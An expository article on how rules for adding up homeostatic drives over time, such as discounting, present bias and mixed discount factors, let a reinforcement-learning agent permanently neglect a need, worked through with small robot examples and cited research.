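# How rules for adding up drives over time allow or prevent the permanent neglect of a need

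## Drives, deficits and three ways to neglect a need

Animals and some artificial agents have several needs to meet. A body must hold its temperature, water and blood sugar near certain values, and a robot must keep its battery charged and its joints oiled. No agent can attend to everything at once, so some needs have to wait. Usually the wait ends, but an agent can also put a need off at every step, with each delay looking acceptable, and so never attend to it. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the agent or its designer adds up unmet needs over time. One rule gives less weight to later unmet needs, another takes the long-run average, and a third counts only the worst moment. These rules can rate the same history differently.

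The idea of a drive comes from psychology, and the rules for adding up drives over time come mostly from machine learning. The theory of concurrent programs defines exactly what it means for a process never to get its turn.

### Needs, targets and drives

A *need* is a quantity, such as charge, temperature or lubrication, that an agent must keep near a *target*. The *drive* is a signal that measures how far the need is from its target. If a robot's joints should hold 10 units of oil and they hold 7, the robot has a *deficit* of 3. For some needs, too much is as bad as too little. A *signed* drive distinguishes the two, giving −3 for a robot three degrees too cold and +3 for one three degrees too hot, while an unsigned drive gives 3 in both cases.

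The psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of learning, called drive reduction theory, on drives. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, written in 1949, he proposed that when an action closely accompanies a fall in the signals of a need, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same situation. A rat that presses a lever and gets less hungry will press it again. But Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that the theory cannot explain why an animal eats before it is hungry, because there is no drive yet to reduce.

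Explaining that requires an agent that looks ahead. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action. A *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each situation. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps it takes into account. Many agents have no sharp cut-off and instead use a *discount factor*, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. They multiply each reward or cost by γ once for every step it lies in the future.

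Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts Hull's drives into this framework. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the internal state as a point in a space with one axis for each need. The targets form another point, and the drive measures the distance between the two:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^p)^(1/q)

Here hᵢ is the level of need i, hᵢ* is its target, and p and q are exponents that the modeller chooses. With p = q = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so a meal earns a positive reward when the animal is hungry. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the same meal on a full stomach earns a negative reward because it moves the state past its target. Keramati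 and Gutkin also proved that, for γ below 1, maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of drives. We can therefore discuss costs instead of rewards. The *per-step cost* is what a drive, or all drives together, contributes at one time step.

An agent of this kind will accept a worse state now for a better one later. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, in which body temperature rises away from its target because the heat helps the body's defences, and this lowers the total deviation over the whole illness. Waiting like this is a normal part of regulation rather than neglect, but it is hard to say when waiting has gone wrong.

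Needs also come back. Laurencon and colleagues object that in the original theory the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent could reach its target once and then do nothing. In their version the state also drifts on its own, much as a body uses up food even at rest, so the agent has to return to each need repeatedly.

### Combining across drives and across time

An agent with several needs must weigh its drives against each other at each moment, and must also weigh each drive's current value against its later values.

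Designers handle the first direction in different ways. The agent in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a weighted sum of its battery deficit and time pressure. Metoyer (2026) adds the squares of three drives in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Hull let incompatible reactions compete, and only the strongest occurred.

The choice of formula determines whether one deficit affects the reward for reducing another. Under the straight-line distance, if the oil deficit is 3 and the battery is exactly on target, oiling the joints lowers the drive from 3 to 0, a reward of 3. If the battery is 4 units short, the same oiling lowers the drive from 5 to 4, a reward of 1. The emptier the battery, the smaller the reward for oiling the joints. Keramati and Gutkin regard this as a strength of their formula because animals show the same pattern. Hunger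 inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Under Metoyer's sum of squares, the reward for oiling is 9 in both cases.

Permanent neglect, though, concerns what happens over time, so the second direction matters more. Suppose one robot's oil drive is 3 at every step, while another's repeats the cycle 0, 0, 0, 8. The second robot is better off by the long-run average, which is 2 against the first robot's 3, but worse off by the worst value reached, which is 8 against 3. The two directions also interact. If a robot's battery is always 4 units short, oiling away a deficit of 3 earns 1 at every step rather than 3, and whatever rule then adds up the steps is applied only to those smaller numbers.

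### Abandonment, growing gaps and chronic shortfall

Neglect can take three forms. We can compare them using a robot whose oil deficit rises by 1 at each step without oil and returns to 0 when the robot oils its joints fully.

*Abandonment* means that after some step, the agent never serves the need again. In the table below, the first robot oils its joints at steps 3 and 6 and then stops permanently.

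*Growing gaps* means that the agent never stops returning to the need, but the waits between services have no upper limit. The second robot oils its joints at steps 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, with each interval one step longer than the last. It will always oil them again, but the wait eventually exceeds any fixed number of steps.

*Chronic shortfall* means that the need stays below its target forever, at a level that no single check rejects. The third robot adds a few drops at every step, just enough to hold the deficit at 2, so its alarm, which goes off only above 2, never sounds. Counting services would not reveal the neglect, because this robot services the need more often than the other two.

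| Oil deficit at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Growing gaps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chronic shortfall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Computer scientists have taken growing gaps seriously for decades. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, consider two processes, l and r, that share one processor and run in the order lrllrlllrllll and so on. The usual definition calls a schedule fair if both processes run infinitely often, so this schedule is fair even though r waits longer every time. Alur and Henzinger therefore propose a stricter definition, which requires some fixed limit on the wait, even if nobody knows what it is. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular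 Games*, defend the stricter definition by arguing that a component that meets only the usual one may be of little use in practice, since its response time has no bound.

Alur and Henzinger also observe that if a non-random scheduler with finite memory is fair, there is a limit to its waits, so the gaps cannot keep growing. The gaps also cannot keep growing for a robot with a fixed, non-random policy whose whole situation is the same each time it oils its joints. It can abandon the need, but it cannot wait longer and longer, because the same wait follows every service. For gaps to keep growing, something must keep changing from one service to the next, such as a counter or a price that keeps rising.

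### Why a short test can miss all three

If we run the three robots for six steps and reject any whose deficit rises above 2, all of them pass. In a nine-step test, the first two fail because their deficits reach 3 at step 9. This test doesn't distinguish between those two, because their deficits are identical from step 4 to step 9. They differ only at step 10, when one of them oils its joints again. The third robot passes with this limit however long the test runs.

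A longer and stricter test would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because a robot that abandons its joints after step 1,000 has a spotless record until then. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the general reason. Under some requirements, something good must happen eventually or keep happening. One of the paper's examples is freedom from starvation, in which a process makes progress infinitely often. Every finite record can still continue in a way that satisfies such a requirement. However long the robot has gone without oil, it might oil its joints at the next step, and a deficit that has stood at 2 for a year may be gone tomorrow. Alur and Henzinger show that the same is true of limits on waiting when the limit is unspecified.

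Lamport mentions two ways around this in *Session 9 Liveness*. The first is to set a deadline. No finite run can show that something will never happen, but the first billion years are enough to check whether it happens "within a billion years". Likewise, a test can check whether the robot gets oil at least every 20 steps. The second is to study the algorithm as well as its output, since someone who knows how a program works can sometimes infer that it will never reach a certain state. Analyzing a rule for adding up drives, with a few numbers, may therefore be enough to prove a permanent neglect that no trial run could establish.

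### Drives that accumulate, saturate or fade

How much neglect adds to the total also depends on what the drive does while the need goes unserved. An *accumulating* drive keeps rising (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ...). A *saturating* drive stops at a ceiling (1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, ...). A *fading* drive rises and then sinks to 0, where it stays, even though the need is no better met (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, ...). After 100 steps without service, the accumulating drive totals 5,050, the saturating drive 297 and the fading drive 9.

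Metoyer's experiments use saturating drives. The agents had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, and they had one drive each for exploring, grasping and opening. Each drive starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount per step and stops at 1. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20 per step, an unserved drive reaches the ceiling after ten steps, and further neglect adds nothing to it. Episodes could last 640 steps. At this growth rate, most of the trained agents spent their episodes repeatedly trying to pick up and drop the key. That kept the grasping drive at 0.10 to 0.33 on average, while the exploring drive stood at 0.90 to 0.96 and the opening drive at 1.00. Metoyer calculated that solving the task would have earned much more under the same reward, so the ceiling alone does not explain the neglect. The agents had also failed to learn the better-rewarded behaviour.

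Hull's own hunger drive is a fading drive. Hull multiplied a component that rises with the hours since the last meal by one that falls from 1 to 0 as starvation weakens the animal. The product peaks at about 59 hours without food and falls to the threshold for any reaction at around 100. This is a reasonable description of a starving animal, but designing an artificial agent to minimise this drive would be a bad mistake, because the agent could make its hunger disappear by waiting past the peak without eating.

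### A robot with two needs

An invented example, with numbers small enough to check by hand, shows how the rules differ. A robot has need A, battery charge, and need B, joint lubrication. While B goes unserved, it incurs a penalty of x = 1 per step. Serving B removes this penalty from the next step on, but the trip to the oil drains the battery, so A incurs a penalty of k = 10 at the step when B is served. In the basic version, one service lasts forever, so k is a *one-off penalty*.

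At any single step, the total drive is 1 if the robot waits and 11 if it serves B. The 11 includes 10 from A and B's usual 1, because the relief starts a step later. A robot that counts only the current step faces the same choice every time, so it always waits. Its total drive never exceeds 1, but its joints never get any oil. A longer planning horizon can change the outcome. Over 10 steps, the drives add up to 10 if the robot always waits and 11 if it serves B immediately, so it still waits. Over 12 steps, the totals are 12 and 11, so it goes for the oil.

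Two variants add the complications above. In the first, a service lasts only m steps, so k becomes a *recurring price*. Each service has a price of 10 and spares B a cost of 20 when m = 20, but only 4 when m = 4. In the second case, under plain addition, the robot does better to leave the joints dry, however far ahead it looks.

In the second variant, B's drive accumulates, and its penalty rises by 1 with each unserved step. The total penalty for neglect is 10 after four steps and 55 after ten, which soon exceeds the penalty for a lasting service. But the robot that counts only the current step still never goes to serve B. When B's penalty reaches 50, for example, the robot incurs 50 at that step if it waits and 60 if it serves B.

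If B's drive instead rises and then fades, following the series 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, the drives add up to 9 under lifelong neglect and 11 under immediate service, so even a robot that gives every future step full weight leaves its joints dry permanently.

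## Discounted cumulative cost

The robot's choice changed when its planning horizon grew from 10 steps to 12. With discounting, the choice depends on γ instead. The *discounted cumulative cost* is

C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + γ³C₃ + …

where Cₜ is the per-step cost t steps from now. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the same sum, with rewards in place of costs, and lets γ take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0 only the current step counts. At any higher value every future step counts for something, yet the total stays finite as long as the per-step costs stay below some ceiling. A cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

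### The break-even point

In the running example, x = 1 is the penalty per step for dry joints, and k = 10 is the price of the trip that ends it. The robot incurs the current step's penalty either way, so only the later ones matter to its choice. If it never goes, they add up to

γx + γ²x + γ³x + … = γx/(1 − γ)

The trip is worth making if this sum exceeds k, which happens when γ is greater than k/(k + x). Here the break-even value of γ is 10/11, or about 0.909.

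| γ | Value of lasting relief | Price of the trip | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | Never go |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | Never go |
| 0.95 | 19 | 10 | Go at once |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 | Go at once |

Lasting relief is worth eleven times as much with a discount factor of 0.99 as with one of 0.9.

The same arithmetic can produce a chronic shortfall. Suppose the robot can use a spray that costs 2 and halves the penalty, and a full service afterwards, which removes the other half, costs another 8. At γ = 0.9, removing each half is worth 4.5. The robot uses the spray but never gets the service, because 8 is more than 4.5, so the rest of the deficit remains forever.

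If a service lasts only m steps, the sum stops after m terms and the relief is worth γx(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ). With m = 20, the break-even γ rises from 0.909 to about 0.928. With m = 4, the trip is not worthwhile at any γ, as was the case under plain addition.

A plan can have a nearly optimal total cost and still end in permanent neglect. With m = 20 and γ = 0.99, the best plan oils the joints every 20 steps and has a total cost of about 56. A plan that does the same for 1,000 steps and then abandons the joints costs only about 0.002 more, because γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. A robot that recalculates its best action at every step will not abandon the joints, since doing so at step 1,000 would cost 44 more than continuing, measured from that step. But a learning algorithm that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best total, measured from the start, could end up with the plan that abandons them.

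### One decision rather than endless delay

It is tempting to say that the robot with γ = 0.9 keeps putting the trip off. In fact it decides, once, that the trip is not worth making. Seen from now, the net gain from going n steps later is

γⁿ(γx/(1 − γ) − k)

The term in brackets doesn't depend on n. If it is positive, the gain is largest at n = 0, so the robot goes immediately. If it is negative, going at any time brings a loss, but the loss shrinks the longer the robot waits. At γ = 0.9 the term equals −1, so going now loses 1, going in ten steps loses about 0.35, and never going loses nothing. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the robot never goes.

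Economists know this result from the study of human procrastination. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) considers a person who can pay a cost c once and then gain a benefit v in every later period. With a constant discount factor δ, the task is worth doing if δv/(1 − δ) is at least c, which is the robot's break-even test in different notation. If a task fails this test, the paper does not count never doing it as procrastination. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) extends the model to projects with two stages. People with consistent preferences start and finish immediately if the project's discounted value is positive, and otherwise never start. People in these models procrastinate only if they give the present extra weight, so that their discounting is no longer exponential, and underestimate how strongly they will favor the present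 in later periods.

To fix the robot, its designer has to raise γ, lower the cost assigned to the trip, or raise the cost assigned to dry joints. A reminder or a promise to go tomorrow would not help, because the robot has no intention that it is failing to carry out.

### Penalties that rise and penalties that level off

So far the penalty for dry joints has stayed at 1. If it rises instead, the question is when one more step of waiting stops being worthwhile. By waiting a step, the robot incurs the next penalty, c, which counts as γc from where it stands. It also pushes the price of the trip one step into the future, which saves (1 − γ)k. For a penalty that never falls, the robot should therefore go as soon as the next penalty reaches

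k(1 − γ)/γ

With k = 10, this threshold is about 1.1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.5, 90 at γ = 0.1 and 990 at γ = 0.01. A penalty that rises by 1 at each step eventually passes any such threshold, so the robot eventually goes however heavily it discounts the future, provided that γ is above 0.

This holds beyond the example. Suppose the cost of a service never exceeds K, and the costs after it never exceed M per step. Serving the need now then adds at most K + γM/(1 − γ) to the current penalty c, while waiting one more step adds at least γc. If the penalty rises without limit, γc eventually exceeds the most that serving could add, so abandonment is never optimal for any γ between 0 and 1. If the penalty starts rising again after each service, the same argument applies each time, and the robot keeps returning to serve the need.

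The guarantee may not protect the joints, because "eventually" can mean almost a thousand steps, as it does at γ = 0.01, and they may not last that long.

It also depends on the cost of the trip staying bounded. Suppose worn joints take longer to oil, so that a trip always costs ten times the current penalty. At γ = 0.5, when the penalty is p, the trip costs 10p and prevents future penalties worth p + 2. The trip already costs more than it prevents at p = 1, and the gap widens as p grows, so the robot never goes, even though its penalty rises forever.

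A saturating penalty removes the guarantee. If the penalty levels off below the threshold, going for the oil is never worthwhile. With the series 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, …, the robot permanently neglects its joints whenever γ is below 10/13, or about 0.77. At γ = 0.7, for instance, the threshold is about 4.3, but the penalty never exceeds 3.

When costs are bounded, a high γ still provides a different kind of guarantee. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an agent that incurs a cost whenever it violates a safety constraint. If the agent can reach a feasible set, where it can avoid all further violations, then for every γ close enough to 1, the policy with the least discounted cost enters that set in a finite number of steps. The proof uses the fact that reaching the set takes a limited number of steps, each with a limited cost, whereas staying outside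 means repeatedly incurring at least some minimum cost, and the discounted sum of those costs grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on how often the cost recurs. If dry joints cost the robot 1 only at every tenth step, the break-even γ rises from 0.909 to about 0.9905. The proof also requires a state where the costs end. A robot whose oil lasts four steps has no such state, so no γ makes servicing worthwhile at a cost of 10 each time.

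For most physical needs, the bounded case is the realistic one. A battery's charge, for example, cannot fall below zero. Laurencon and colleagues assume that every internal variable has limits, so the drive computed from those variables also has a maximum. A penalty can rise forever only if it depends on something without such a limit, such as the number of steps since the last service.

### Rewarding the fall in a drive

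All of this concerns an agent that minimises drives. In homeostatic reinforcement learning the agent instead maximises the fall in its total drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. One might hope that rewarding improvement would make an agent more willing to attend to a neglected need. But the equivalence that Keramati and Gutkin proved rules this out, and the proof takes only three lines:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

= (D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …) − (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

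= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase its discounted reward only by lowering the discounted sum of drives in the last bracket. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the target, where the drive is 0. It also holds for paths that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded.

In the running example, the robot starts with a total drive of 1. If it waits forever, the drive never changes and every reward is 0. If it goes for the oil, the drive jumps to 11 and then falls to 0, so the rewards are −10 and +11. The break-even point is the same as before. At γ = 0.9 the rewards are worth −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, so the robot stays where it is and never gets the oil. At γ = 0.99 they are worth +0.89, so it goes.

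At γ = 1 the factor 1 − γ is 0, so the sum of drives drops out and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Going for the oil now earns −10 + 11 = 1, and going after a thousand steps with dry joints also earns 1. Keramati and Gutkin point out that a policy can then let the internal state stray far enough to threaten survival and still earn as much as the shortest path to the target. An agent that doesn't discount can always make up for a deviation later. They conclude that discounting is necessary for keeping the body stable.

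That conclusion holds for rewards for drive reduction, whose long-run average has the same cancellation, but not for an agent that adds up the drives themselves over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Such an agent still has a reason to hurry. The robot's total drive is 11 if it goes now and 111 if it goes after 100 steps.

A seemingly harmless change to the reward can cause the same problem at any γ. Yoshida and colleagues mention a link between drive-reduction rewards and reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. The standard way to do this without changing which policy is best would use Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, which differs from Keramati and Gutkin's reward only in multiplying Dₜ₊₁ by γ. The discounted sum of these terms is D₀ for every path with bounded drives, so an agent with no other reward has no reason to serve any need.

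The equivalence carries over to continuous time, where the reward is the rate at which the drive falls. Laurencon and colleagues use integration by parts to show that

V = d + ln(γ) · J

where V is the discounted reward still to come, d is the current drive and J is the discounted integral of future drives. Since ln(γ) is negative for γ below 1, the policy with the highest V is again the one with the lowest J. They objected to the original version because its discount factor applied once per action, however much time passed between actions. In continuous time, γ applies to time itself. The robot's lasting relief is then worth x/(−ln γ), and the break-even point becomes e^(−x/k), or about 0.905 instead of 0.909.

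Because the two aims agree, the agent can learn J directly without a separate reward, which saves computing one derivative. Laurencon and colleagues train one neural network to predict how the agent's state will change and another to estimate J. The agent usually picks the action with the lowest combination of the upcoming drive and the estimated change in J, but sometimes acts at random to explore.

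*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on an agent with two needs, whose target levels were 1 and 2. The agent had to find two resources in a square field, in runs of 6,000 to 14,000 iterations. During early exploration, both levels fell to zero and below. By about 6,000 iterations the agent was beginning to reach the first target, and by 8,000 it was approaching the second as well. In the longest run, its behaviour stabilised with both needs near their targets. This shows that an agent can learn to meet two needs by estimating J, but it had little reason to neglect either one, because the resources did not move and the fatigue from walking between them did not count towards the drive.

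### The price of death

That agent could also continue with a negative amount in its body. A real agent would have died, and if costs stop at death, neglect can have a low total cost.

Suppose the robot's joints seize up after six more steps without oil, and it shuts down for good. If the shutdown itself has no assigned cost, neglect costs at most 6 in total, while the trip still costs 10. The robot therefore skips the trip and seizes up at every γ, including 0.99, where lasting relief would otherwise be worth 99. This sum penalizes neglect of a fatal need less than neglect of a merely unpleasant one, because the fatal need's penalties end sooner, although the designer may have assumed that the fatal need would take priority.

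Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for idealised agents. They define death as the point after which an agent perceives nothing more and takes no more actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. An agent that knows its environment and whose rewards are never negative will avoid certain death if some other action is worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it will seek death whenever it can. Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to such an agent, but here it can reverse the choice, because the reward for death stays at 0. An agent that minimises drives is at risk of seeking death, since its costs are negative rewards and the highest reward it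 can get while alive is 0.

*ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which a goal state and an unsafe state both end the task, and every move has a cost of 1. With no extra penalty for the unsafe state, the best policy goes straight there to avoid the cost of being stuck in an intermediate state. If the cost of entering the unsafe state exceeds 2, the best policy goes to the goal instead.

The remedy is to add a penalty for death, and heavier discounting requires a larger one. If the penalty applies once, at the step after the robot's six remaining steps, it must exceed about 4.5 at γ = 0.99 to make the trip for oil worthwhile, about 12 at γ = 0.9, and 1,150 at γ = 0.5.

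Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out a price that is always high enough in a deterministic setting. They treat failure as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it incurs a cost C at every step. They also assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it follows within H steps. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards per step. An agent that takes a fatal action gets at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, while one that stays safe gets at least r_min forever. The safe action is better whenever

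C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For an agent whose per-step costs range from 0 to some maximum, r_max is 0 and the condition reduces to C exceeding that maximum divided by γᴴ. The robot's maximum is 11, so at γ = 0.9 and H = 10, a C of about 32 is enough. If the damage takes up to 100 steps to show, the formula gives a threshold of more than 400,000. Setting C high enough is therefore hardest for slow failures, which designers are also most likely to overlook.

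Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this formula and tested it on four simulated robots that had to run without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their head. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and estimated the highest and lowest rewards from the data during training. For three of the robots, they removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward for running would not already discourage falling. Their algorithm performed about as well as several other safety methods, with far fewer violations.

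*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions about the system and with bounded rewards, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. Larger penalties also work in theory, but the paper warns that a very large one can make an agent explore poorly and make the problem hard to solve numerically. Designers often can't compute the smallest penalty that works, so in practice they have to guess.

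Current test environments treat death differently. In the versions that *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes, the simulated half-cheetah incurs a penalty of 1 on the step that ends the run. The four-legged Go1 robot receives 0 on that step, and the simulated ant still receives its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus the usual penalties for moving. The ant still has a reason not to fall, because falling forfeits all later bonuses, which at γ = 0.99 could be worth up to 99. An agent that only minimises drives has no bonuses to lose, so its designer has to include a penalty for death in the cost.

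Drive-reduction rewards include their own penalty for death. If the robot seizes up with its total drive at 1 and receives nothing afterwards, all its rewards have been 0, just as if it had lived forever with dry joints. In general, when the rewards stop at some drive, the total is the same as if that drive had lasted forever. At γ = 0.99 the trip for oil still yields +0.89, so a robot with these rewards makes the trip, while one that adds up its drives until death does not. Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence fails here because the robot's path ends away from the target. The penalty may still be too small, because death counts as no worse than being stuck at the last drive, and a saturating drive may not be very high at the end.

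## Plans that always serve the need later

A consistent discounter that abandons a need never plans to serve it. Other agents always plan to serve the need but never do. At every step, their best plan is to serve the need a little later, and they replace that plan with a new one before the time comes.

Such plans usually arise because the agent's preference between two future dates changes as the dates get closer. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent's discounting *time-consistent* if the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. They prove that this holds exactly when the weights the agent uses at any later step are its original weights multiplied by a single number. If step 8 counts twice as much as step 9 today, it must still count twice as much when step 8 arrives. The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that when weights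 depend only on the length of the delay, only exponential discounting is time-consistent.

### Extra weight on the present

An agent with *present-biased* preferences gives full weight to the current step and multiplies everything later by an extra factor β, on top of ordinary discounting with a factor δ. Take the robot whose dry joints cost 1 per step and whose trip for oil costs 10, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. Leaving out the current step's penalty, which it incurs in any case, its options look like this:

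| Plan | Cost as seen now |
|---|---|
| Go now | 10 |
| Go at the next step | 5.4 |
| Go in 2 steps | 5.9 |
| Go in 11 steps | 9.7 |
| Go in 12 steps | 10.1 |
| Never go | 49.5 |

The 5.4 is 0.5 × 0.99 × 11, where the 11 is the trip plus one more step with dry joints. Going at the next step has the lowest total of any plan. At the next step the table is the same, so the robot again plans to go one step later. It never goes, although it rates never going as by far the worst outcome.

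These weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's test. While a step is still in the future, it counts about 1.01 times as much as the one after it, but once it becomes the current step, it counts 2.02 times as much.

O'Donoghue and Rabin call this robot *naive* because it believes it will carry out its plan. A *sophisticated* agent has the same preferences but correctly predicts its own later choices. With the numbers above, a sophisticated robot would accept a delay of up to 11 steps. If it foresaw a longer delay, it would go immediately, so it goes within 11 steps.

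A small error in self-prediction can undo this. Suppose the robot's β is 0.5, but the robot believes β will be 0.52 from the next step on. It then expects its later selves to accept a delay of at most 10 steps, so it expects to go within 11 steps if it doesn't go now. It can tolerate that delay, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never goes. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some worthwhile task the agent never does.

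They also show that adding a better option can lead the robot to neglect the need. Suppose the robot can use a spray that costs 0.4 and halves the penalty for dry joints. If the spray is the only option, the naive robot uses it immediately, because waiting one step would save about 0.20 but add about 0.25 in penalties. If a full service is also available at a cost of 10, the robot plans to get that at the next step. The spray would then save only 0.25 before the service made it redundant, which is less than the 0.4 it costs, so the robot does neither.

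An accumulating drive ends this kind of delay. By postponing the trip one step, the naive robot gains 5.05 but loses 0.495 times the next penalty, so it goes once that penalty exceeds about 10.2. If the drive saturates at 3, the penalty never gets that large, and the robot keeps postponing the trip.

O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that endless delay is partly an artefact of a simple model. In real life a deadline may intervene, or people may notice that they never keep to their plans, though the two economists suspect that such learning is slow and doesn't carry over well from one situation to another. Their earlier article, *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), gives an example with a deadline. Someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person with consistent preferences writes the report on the first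 Saturday, and a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 writes it on the second. A naive person with the same β puts it off until the deadline forces them to write it on the last Saturday, so they miss the best film.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

Many planning programs look a fixed number of steps ahead, so their horizon moves forward with each step they take. The robot that looked only 10 steps ahead never planned a trip for oil, because it never found the trip worthwhile. It was short-sighted rather than postponing a trip it had planned.

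A moving horizon can also cause real postponement. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current step and the next one. It can take a reward once, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The reward one step ahead is always larger, so the agent always plans to take that one and ends up with nothing. In the same situation, an agent with exponential discounting would wait for a while and then take the reward, because the gains from waiting shrink.

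Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often use horizons of this kind and that this seldom seems to hurt their play, presumably because few games have rewards with this structure. They also prove that cutting off a consistent discount function does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away. A horizon that ends on a fixed date, such as the end of a known lifetime, is fully time-consistent because no new dates are added as time passes.

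The same distinction applies to deadlines. Suppose a designer requires every plan to include a trip for oil within the next five steps, and the robot otherwise minimises discounted cost with γ = 0.9. Going after n steps has a discounted cost of 9 + 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 for going now and about 9.6 for going in five steps. The robot schedules the trip for the last permitted step, then replans one step later and postpones it by another step. Before the requirement, the robot never planned a trip. Now every plan includes one, but the robot still never goes. A deadline five steps after a fixed date would have made it go.

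### Drives with different discount factors

Permanent postponement can also arise when every drive, taken alone, has perfectly consistent exponential discounting. A designer might discount battery costs at 0.5 per step, on the grounds that the robot will soon recharge, and joint costs at 0.9, because wear has longer effects. If the robot goes for oil after n steps, the net value of the trip is

9(0.9)ⁿ − 10(0.5)ⁿ

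where 9 is the value of lasting relief for the joints and 10 is the price to the battery.

| Steps until the trip (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | −1.00 | 3.10 | 4.79 | 5.31 | 5.28 | 5.00 |

The trip's downside shrinks with delay faster than its benefit does, so a short delay makes the trip look better, and the best plan is to go in three steps. If the robot recalculates at every step with the same formula, it always plans to go in three steps and never goes.

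*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) gives a similar example with two people instead of two drives. Alice and Bob each earn $3 million a year from a hotel. If they each spend $1 million on improvements, they will each earn $6 million a year afterwards. Alice has a yearly discount factor of 2/3 and would invest immediately, while Bob has a factor of 1/3 and would never invest. The sum of their discounted payoffs is highest if they invest after exactly two years. A manager who recalculated the best plan each year would always plan to invest two years later.

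Adding up drives with different discount factors produces something very like present bias. If two drives discount at 0.5 and 0.9 and count equally, their average weight falls from 1 to 0.70 after one step, then to 0.53 and 0.43. The first step of delay removes 30% of the weight, but the third removes only about 19% of what remains. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors always creates a present bias. When they asked participants to choose on behalf of others, three quarters showed such a bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply a related theorem to a single decision maker with several "personalities", who is in much the same position as an agent with several drives. Such a decision maker must be time-inconsistent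 unless one personality dictates every choice.

### Pitis's theorem and remedy

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes the corresponding argument for artificial agents, using the example of an agent that procrastinates when choosing between work and play. The paper sets out axioms that a combination of several objectives should satisfy. The agent should choose between uncertain prospects as expected utility theory requires. Its preferences should be dynamically consistent, so that it still prefers the same plan after taking a step as it did before. It should also respect unanimity among its objectives.

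A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Pitis proves that when objectives may have different discount factors, no Markovian reward can combine them in a way that satisfies all the axioms, even if each objective's own reward is Markovian.

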